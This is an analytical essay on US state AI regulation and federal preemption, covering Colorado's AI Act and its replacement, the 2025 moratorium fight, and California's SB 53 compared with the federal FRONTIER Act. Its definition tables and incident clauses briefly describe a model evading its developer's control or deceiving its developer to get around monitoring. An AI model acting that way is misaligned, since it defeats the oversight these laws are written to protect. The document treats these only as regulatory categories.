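Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the bill on May 17, 2024. He wrote that he did so "with reservations," according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He warned that state rules "in a patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and competition. He wanted Congress to take over the subject and hoped that signing the bill would start a national conversation.

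The bill's sponsor, state Senator Robert Rodriguez, had tried to prevent a patchwork of state laws. He and a Connecticut state senator, James Maroney, wrote identical bills as a framework for other states or the federal government. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto Maroney's. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut, and his bill passed the House 41–22 with about six Democrats opposed. The next year Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it. When Congress took up the patchwork argument in 2025, only Colorado had a broad law on AI discrimination, and its requirements had not taken effect. Illinois and New York City had narrower rules on hiring software.

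### Delay, a lawsuit and a new law

Weeks after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the act, according to xAI's later complaint against the state, published by Law360. They failed to agree on how to do so. In 2025 Polis, Weiser, a U.S. senator, two House members and the mayor of Denver pressed for a delay, and that August the legislature moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

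On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the act. The legislature replaced the act a month later by much wider margins, 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. The table draws on the earlier summary and on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to guard against discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None; older discrimination laws still apply |
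| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Required |
| After a decision against someone | Notice, correction of data, appeal to a human if feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review on request |
| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | None guaranteed | 60 days where a fix is possible, until 2030 |
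| Start of duties | February 2026, then June 2026; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The privacy group EPIC objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). People rejected by software are still entitled to an explanation and a review, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the software rejects one group more often than another. An individual appeal is unlikely to reveal that pattern.

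Federal pressure was one reason for the rewrite. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client note, links the rewrite to Trump's efforts against state AI laws and to the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act. Colorado's leaders had wanted changes since June 2024, almost a year before Congress considered a ban on state AI laws, so federal pressure probably sped up a retreat already under way.

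Colorado may not be able to enforce even the new law for some time. In April the state and the Justice Department, which had joined xAI's suit, agreed to a pause in enforcement, and the judge's order covers any replacement act from the same session. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the judge decides that request or within 14 days afterward. If the rules became final on December 20, xAI could file as late as January 17, and the order would bar the state from punishing anything a company did before that date or for some time afterward.

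The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for more time, at least a year after the final rules. It complained that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs and was offering only a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

### Why opponents liked the example

Opponents of state AI regulation could point out that Colorado's own governor, Jared Polis, had criticized the state's AI law. In 2025 Polis went further and supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have suspended the act he had signed, according to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. When xAI sued Colorado over the act, it quoted Polis and five other Colorado Democrats to support its case, according to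 News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*.

The subject also suited Republicans. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination," so critics could present the act as enforcing racial preferences. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump said the act might force AI models to produce false results. The act was the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, contrasted "Colorado-style ideological mandates" with state laws on child safety and transparency, which it accepted as protections.

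Colorado's act continued to serve as an example after its repeal. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The state had repealed the law two months earlier, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the tax and spending bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

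Republicans chose this bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions had to be mainly about money. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would have been hard to defend as budget policy, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal funds.

| Version, 2025 | Length | What a state would lose by regulating | State laws left alone |
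|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 22 | Ten years | The power to enforce its AI laws | General laws that treat AI like anything else; laws that ease AI's use; criminal laws |
| Cruz's first text, June 5 | Ten years | Money from a $42 billion federal broadband program | Broadly the same |
| Cruz's later text, late June | Ten years | A share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure | Broadly the same |
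| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 29 | Five years | The same fund | Also laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, if not too burdensome for AI |

The condition became much weaker over time. Split equally, $500 million is $10 million a state, and California would be unlikely to give up its AI laws for that amount. The ban would have held mainly in states that needed the money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, argued that the wording still put the rest of the broadband program at risk, and that possibility troubled senators from rural states.

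Blackburn's deal with Cruz lasted about a day. Its exemptions covered only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have argued in court that almost any serious rule imposed such a burden. On the evening of June 30 she dropped the deal and joined Cantwell, Susan Collins of Maine and Ed Markey of Massachusetts in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99–1 at about 4:30 the next morning.

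That margin overstates the support for state AI laws. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so Cruz must have voted to remove his own proposal. The 47 Democrats and independents needed four Republicans to remove it, and once they clearly had them, the other senators had little to gain by voting to keep it. Republican leaders were also short of votes for the bill as a whole and could not risk a quarrel over AI. The bill passed 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

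### Who turned the Republicans

State officials of both parties opposed the moratorium almost immediately. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against it on May 16. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed another. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove it. The governors probably mattered most, because Democrats were already opposed and the result depended on a few Republicans.

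These letters were similar to the memorials that state legislators rated so poorly in Gollob and Leckrone's survey. They had a better chance of influencing Congress because they concerned one provision that senators would vote on within weeks, and because the senders were defending laws they had already passed. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports two reasons Republican senators gave for opposing the provision. Some thought their states had valuable AI rules, and some disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Only the first reason shows state AI laws influencing Congress.

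Child-safety groups supplied much of the public argument against the moratorium. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents, campaigned against it, and more than 140 organizations signed a joint letter opposing it. A ban on state laws that protected children from chatbots was much harder to defend on television than a ban on state laws that required impact assessments. Conservative activists, including Steve Bannon, also attacked the moratorium as a gift to technology companies.

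Blackburn also had the music business to consider. In March 2024 Tennessee had enacted the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) with no votes against it in either chamber. A 1984 state law, which followed a fight over who could profit from Elvis Presley's image, already gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, and the ELVIS Act added their voice. It also lets an artist, or a record company with exclusive rights to the artist's work, sue anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. Because that part is aimed at AI tools, the House moratorium could have suspended it.

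When Blackburn abandoned the deal, she said the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." The creators included Nashville's music industry, which was well organized and cared about the Tennessee law she wanted to protect. A month later she announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee, in which both the law and the industry would matter. This is the clearest case so far of one state's law affecting how a senator acted on an AI question.

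Still, a senator's home-state law does not reliably have this effect. Texas enacted a broad AI law on June 22, 2025, while Cruz was trying to pass the moratorium. Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, although he was a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on voice and image copies that the music industry supports.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to add a ban to the annual defense authorization act, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do it. This time 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing the ban. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block any version they disliked. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the best place for the ban, and the final text did not include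 it.

Trump then used lawsuits and federal funds to pursue limits on state AI laws that Congress had twice declined to enact. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, called for a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. States whose laws the Commerce Department judged "onerous" would lose leftover money from the broadband program. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to consider federal rules or statements that might displace state law.

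The order also called for a legislative proposal, on which the administration made concessions. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text, bars the proposal from overriding state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on the government's own purchase and use of AI. A draft leaked in November did not include these exceptions. Officials were most likely trying to remove the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium in July, which included child safety.

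These exemptions limit only what the White House may ask of Congress, so they do not bind the task force. In August 2026, for example, the Justice Department filed a statement in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which schoolchildren have used on their classmates. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but it argued that Minnesota went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

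In the Colorado case, the department went further and joined xAI as a party. It claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because companies would have to monitor the race and sex of the people their software judged and adjust the results. The judge allowed the department to join the day it asked, since the Civil Rights Act gives the government a right to join such cases. The claim has little bearing on whether states may regulate AI in general, because a court could accept all of it without affecting other states' chatbot and deepfake laws.

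A 2023 Supreme Court decision is an obstacle to the administration's broader theories. The Court upheld a California law, challenged by pork producers, that barred the sale of meat from tightly confined pigs, although most of those pigs lived in other states. States can use the same reasoning to defend AI laws that treat local and outside companies alike. Experts who briefed state legislators in January 2026 expected the order to create administrative obstacles and end up in court, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*.

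The order does not seem to have deterred many states. By Brennen's count, they were only slightly behind the previous year's pace on July 1, 2026, and the small slowdown could be because it was an election year and some states had shorter sessions.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its framework for what it called a "minimally burdensome national standard." It recommended that Congress bar states from regulating how companies develop AI and from penalizing developers for what others do with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

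Unlike the House text of 2025, the White House proposal paired its limits on states with protections for children and creators. But it included few duties for AI companies, so the exchange was still lopsided.

Blackburn released a draft with much heavier regulation in the same week. She had outlined it in December 2025 as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It combined the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act with a legal duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also have ended the protection that Section 230 gives websites and required reports on jobs lost to AI. In return, her outline would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and most state laws on digital copies of people.

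That last item does not threaten the ELVIS Act, which she had just defended, because the NO FAKES Act spares older state claims and Tennessee's law took effect six months before the cutoff date. The cutoff would protect only the laws of states that legislated early. Legislators elsewhere may see this as a reason to act before Congress does, like the North Carolina towns that rushed to pass smoking rules.

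Neither proposal became law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### The case for one national rule

The patchwork argument is that a company selling software across the country should not have to satisfy 50 different rulebooks. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so the cost falls hardest on small ones. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate by Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, that complying with a California rule similar to Colorado's act would cost about $20,000 per company in the first year. Complying with ten such state rules would cost about $200,000 if they had nothing in common, a significant expense for a firm of eight people.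 However, the estimate is a forecast based on assumed hours of work, made before any company had experience complying with the rule. The total would also be lower where state rules overlap, because a second impact assessment costs less than the first.

Opponents of state AI laws often cite the number of bills. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 of them, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). That number is weak evidence for their position, because most bills fail and only a minority of those that pass put specific mandates on AI companies.

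Colorado's new law and California's separate rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027, which will provide better evidence of how much differing state laws burden companies. A contributor to IAPP described their thresholds as vastly different, so a company could owe notices in one state and nothing in the other for the same software. If the two sets of duties turn out to be expensive to reconcile, supporters of a national rule will have their first real example of a patchwork of state laws.

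Another argument for barring state AI laws is about democracy and does not depend on cost. A developer may find it impractical to make a separate version of a model for Colorado, so Colorado's legislators may in effect decide what Texans can use. Texans cannot vote those legislators out, and Congress is the only legislature that voters in both states elect.

All of this supports a federal rule. It gives much less support to the 2025 moratorium, which contained no federal rule and would have made the law uniform mainly by blocking state laws.

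### The case for state authority

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has rarely passed national rules. It has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, and its main law on AI harms covers intimate images. ChatGPT had been out for two and a half years when the House voted to suspend state AI laws until 2035. During the suspension, anyone harmed by AI in a way Congress had not foreseen would have had to rely on older law.

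The history of other technologies mostly favors them too. States began licensing cars and limiting their speed around 1900, but Congress did not set national safety standards, which displaced conflicting state ones, until 1966. From the 1950s, Congress kept radiation safety at nuclear power plants under federal control, but it set up a federal regulator to oversee it. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new plants because its reasons were economic. In both cases, federal rules replaced state rules or came before them.

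The nearest precedent for barring state laws without setting a federal rule is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Supporters of the AI moratorium can fairly say that the internet flourished afterward. Opponents can note that Congress kept renewing the temporary ban and made it permanent in 2016. A ban on state AI laws could also leave people exposed to dangerous products, which a tax ban does not.

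The closest parallel to Colorado is Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 1, 2016. Food companies that had fought labeling everywhere did not want a separate rule for one small state, so they went to Congress. Within a month of the law's start date, Congress enacted a national disclosure standard that was weaker than Vermont's law and canceled it. The standard let companies use a scannable code in place of words on the package. DeShazo and Freeman would have predicted nearly all of this.

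Colorado's retreat can also count in favor of state authority, because a flawed first AI law does less harm in one state than nationwide, though opponents of state laws cite the retreat as evidence for their side. Legislators passed an ambitious law, heard that it was unworkable, and replaced it within two years, before any company had been fined under it. If Congress had enacted the same text in 2024, repeal would have required passage by both chambers, probably with 60 votes in the Senate, and a president's signature.

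### What the states gained

The states' clearest achievement was blocking the moratorium on state AI laws. Congress dropped it from the budget bill and then from the defense bill, both times after state officials of both parties had organized against it. A rough comparison of the two chambers supports giving those officials some credit. The House approved the moratorium within about ten days of its appearance in committee, before most members had heard from their constituents. The Senate took it up after six weeks of letters from governors, attorneys general and legislators, and removed it.

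In May 2025 Republicans proposed to suspend nearly every state law aimed at AI, and each later proposal from Blackburn, Cruz or the White House conceded more. The administration probably would not have offered exemptions for child safety and data centers if no state had laws on them and no Republican governor had defended those laws. The defeat of the 2025 proposal may also have changed companies' strategy. They had first sought a ban on state laws with no federal standard, but in 2026 they had to bargain over bills that contained one.

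Colorado's act led Congress to take up states' power to regulate AI, but not discrimination by AI systems. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill that would require impact assessments of important automated decisions, was first introduced in 2019, and neither chamber has ever voted on it.

Colorado's act came a year before the moratorium, but the idea of a moratorium might have arisen without it. In May 2024, the month Polis signed the act, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute was already proposing a "learning period" without new AI rules. Similarly, senators published a draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, before Tennessee's legislature had received the ELVIS Act.

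The House moratorium defined an automated decision system as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issues a "score, classification, or recommendation." The same phrases appear in the same order in New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. The House drafters may have taken them from a later state bill that copied the city's law. Either way, wording from a local law helped define what the moratorium was meant to stop cities from regulating.

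Lawmakers' stated reasons are unusually good evidence here because the debate was about the states. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, quotes Cantwell as saying the Senate would not "run over good state consumer protection laws." Trump named Colorado in his order. Neither had much reason to mention the states insincerely, although Trump picked the example that would sound worst to his supporters.

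Industry lobbying, the main alternative explanation for the ban's appearance in Congress, is better understood as the route by which state laws influenced Congress, because those laws caused the lobbying. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules, which investors and other large companies also wanted. California's frontier safety bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had alarmed AI developers more than Colorado's act did. Without Colorado's act, opponents would probably have campaigned for the same ban and used California as their example. Trump's wish to beat China in AI and his party's general dislike of regulation made the White House receptive.

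Besides state officials' objections, the main possible causes of the ban's defeat are the broadband money and the narrow Republican majority. Either might have been enough to defeat it without those objections, since Blackburn needed only three more Republicans. The attempt to pass a ban in the defense bill makes that less likely, because that attempt also failed when state officials objected, and it involved no budget vote or parliamentary deadline.

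## State safety laws for frontier models and the federal FRONTIER Act

Federal drafters have copied far more from California's law on the most powerful AI models than from Colorado's discrimination act. The state and federal texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They address catastrophic risk, roughly the danger that such a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill that defined this risk almost exactly as California had in 2025, but would have stopped California from enforcing most of its law.

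### From a veto to three state laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener. It covered frontier models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training.

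Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. Eight California Democrats in the U.S. House had urged him to veto it, including Scott Peters of San Diego, who would help sponsor the federal bill two years later.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener tried to put those recommendations into law with his next bill, SB 53, which was much milder than SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended it to require yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay that would have given a new auditing industry time to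 grow. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

The final text of *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, requires large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk. The law sets no minimum safety level for models, so a developer with a weak framework complies by following it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but the attorney general can fine only the large ones.

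New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Before Governor Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law more closely, which lowered the threshold to California's 50. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, uses nearly the same definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires the audits that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state to require them every year from large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

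Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator despite having defied the White House on the bill.

The table compares these measures with the two federal texts. It draws on the bills and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the first federal draft with the state laws. California's law and both federal texts shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives at immediate risk.

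| Measure | Fullest duties fall on | Main duties | Deadline to report a serious incident | Outside audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, reasonable care | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2026 | 10% of training computing cost; 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, model reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
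| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, model reports, ownership filings | 72 hours | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, from January 2027 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, model reports, ownership filings, whistleblower protection | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, model reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days | Licensed verifier, every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
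| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Framework, model reports, ownership filings | 72 hours | Yearly; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

### Two federal texts in seven weeks

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research. The Future of Privacy Forum found that its safety rules closely tracked the three state laws. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the section on state law has the heading "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development." The draft would have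 adopted the content of the state laws and suspended the laws themselves.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is called the FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

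Several of the July changes brought the federal text closer to the state laws, usually the stricter ones. The sponsors shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. They added a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois, and the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require, which the Future of Privacy Forum had listed as missing from the draft. But they removed the whistleblower section.

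### California's definition, phrase by phrase

The definition of catastrophic risk is the best place to look for borrowed text because it contains several choices that a drafter working independently would be unlikely to make the same way. The third column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Element | SB 53 | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "Foreseeable and material" | Same | Same |
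| The model's part in the harm | Will "materially contribute" to it | Harm comes "as a result of" the model | Will "materially contribute" to it |
| People | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | Same | Same |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Single incident | Required | Not required | Required |
| Weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "not publicly available" with the same four | As in June, plus cyber weapons |
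| Acts without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Same | Same |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of its developer or user | Same | Same |
| Exclusions | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software's harm | Lawful federal activity only | All three |

The "single incident" requirement excludes deaths spread across separate attacks. If criminals used one model in 20 unrelated attacks that killed three people each, the 60 deaths would pass the threshold in the June draft, but not in SB 53 or H.R. 9925, because no single attack killed more than 50. The sponsors may have cut the phrase to widen the definition, or just to shorten it. They put it back in July, along with the words about material contribution, the two missing exclusions, and California's rule that a fall in a company's share price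 doesn't count as damage.

The June draft also contains what looks like a leftover from California's text. It refers to a model "evading control of such developer," but its definition doesn't mention a developer earlier. SB 53's definition begins with a frontier developer's activities, so the reference makes sense there. Most likely, someone shortened a version of California's sentence and forgot to fix the end.

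H.R. 9925 also refers to its definition of "frontier model" as "subsection (l)," although House drafters number their definitions and this one is number 12. The letter l is the twelfth in the alphabet. California letters its definitions, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer cites a lettered paragraph for the same "technical specifications." This suggests that the House text began as a draft in the state style, though an outside group could have written that draft.

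Both texts also require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and to summarize the risks of their own internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule." Both define critical safety incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, except during a test designed to provoke such behavior. The June draft omitted the deception clause.

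By July, federal lawmakers were thinking about hacking much more than California's legislators had been in 2025. Under SB 53, a stolen model counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or gets hurt, while H.R. 9925 requires a report of any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Cyber weapons appear only in the July bill.

### Where the federal bill goes further

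Under SB 53, each company decides what a good safety framework looks like. H.R. 9925 would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. The federal penalties could also be much larger, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the federal bill, compared with at most $1 million in California if the court treated the delay as one violation.

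The federal bill, H.R. 9925, defines large developers by spending as well as revenue. A retailer that earned $10 billion a year and spent $200 million training a frontier model would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would be large only under the federal bill. A laboratory that had spent billions but had no revenue would avoid the fullest duties under both, because both require revenue.

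The FRONTIER Act's biggest addition to state law is a system of independent verification organizations, which the Commerce Department would license after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would check whether a company follows its own framework, as an ordinary audit does, but would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which no state requires anyone to do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that early versions of a Virginia bill would have created a similar licensing system, before the legislature settled for a study.

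If a verifier delivered its report on June 1, the developer would have until June 15 to explain how it would fix any problems. The verifier would then have until June 22 to judge whether the plan was adequate. By July 1, the developer would have to send the result to Commerce and publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets no direct fine for a poor framework and lets Commerce decide when a developer must make the fixes. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

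The standard that verifiers would apply is open to argument. Under it, a developer has reduced its risks to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks a model will cure cancer could therefore accept a fairly large chance of disaster. Others would want a fixed limit on the risk, whatever the benefits.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives no state official a comparable power. If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the company could ask for a hearing until March 11 and would get a decision by April 10. The order would lapse by April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person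 who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

In return for accepting this power, companies would know that no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company might well prefer an order with deadlines and a hearing to restrictions improvised by a worried president.

### What would be left to the states

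The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would not have affected general laws or rules on how people sell and use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many state laws don't clearly separate development from use. A law on chatbot notices to users would probably have survived, but one that required a company to train its chatbot differently might not have.

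Section 9 of H.R. 9925 would instead bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over what they buy. The July bill's bar is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date. California would need Congress to change the law before it could enforce SB 53 again, whereas the draft would have let it resume after three years.

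The wording leaves some doubt about which state laws the Act would override. Neither the section nor the definitions explain "new." California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026, but the sponsors promise one national standard, so they presumably meant to replace it. The part on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any AI model, not just frontier models, so it might stop a state from requiring the maker of a small medical model to report failures. SB 53's whistleblower protections are not on the list and would probably survive. A ban on deploying superintelligence, like Bloomington's, might also survive because it is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting.

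On most points the states would lose little protection at first, because the federal duties are at least as strict as theirs, but they would lose the chance to tighten the rules later. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a company built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Commerce could not extend the law to cover it, and courts would have to decide whether a state could regulate it. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that more legislation might then be needed.

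State attorneys general could also sue for penalties and sign up to receive companies' confidential reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the June draft, compares this to the Clean Air Act and describes one standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government is not "a single point of failure." This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, under H.R. 9925, if the U.S. attorney general sues first, no state may sue over the same violations until that case ends. An administration that wanted to shield a company could file early and proceed slowly.

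California had prepared for a federal law. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A 72-hour federal deadline would easily qualify. The legislature also barred cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it evidently does not object to preemption in principle.

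Congress will soon have some evidence on how California's approach works, because the state must begin publishing summaries of reported incidents from January 1, 2027. The federal bill would not require a summary until 2028. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### Supporters, critics and rival drafts

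The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State lawmakers responded with an open letter the same month. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, as saying the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought Congress should reject the draft as written but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers an excellent first step.

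The July bill came fairly close to that advice and won over some of the critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supports it because the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. AVERI has an obvious reason to like the bill, which requires the kind of outside audits of AI companies that the group promotes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave employees no way to report violations.

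Free-market critics want more preemption. The Senate had been working on a draft since at least September, and by early October Senator Maria Cantwell, who had led the fight against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, had put forward her own frontier AI framework. In a commentary on her framework for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute." He thought earlier digital technologies had shown that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

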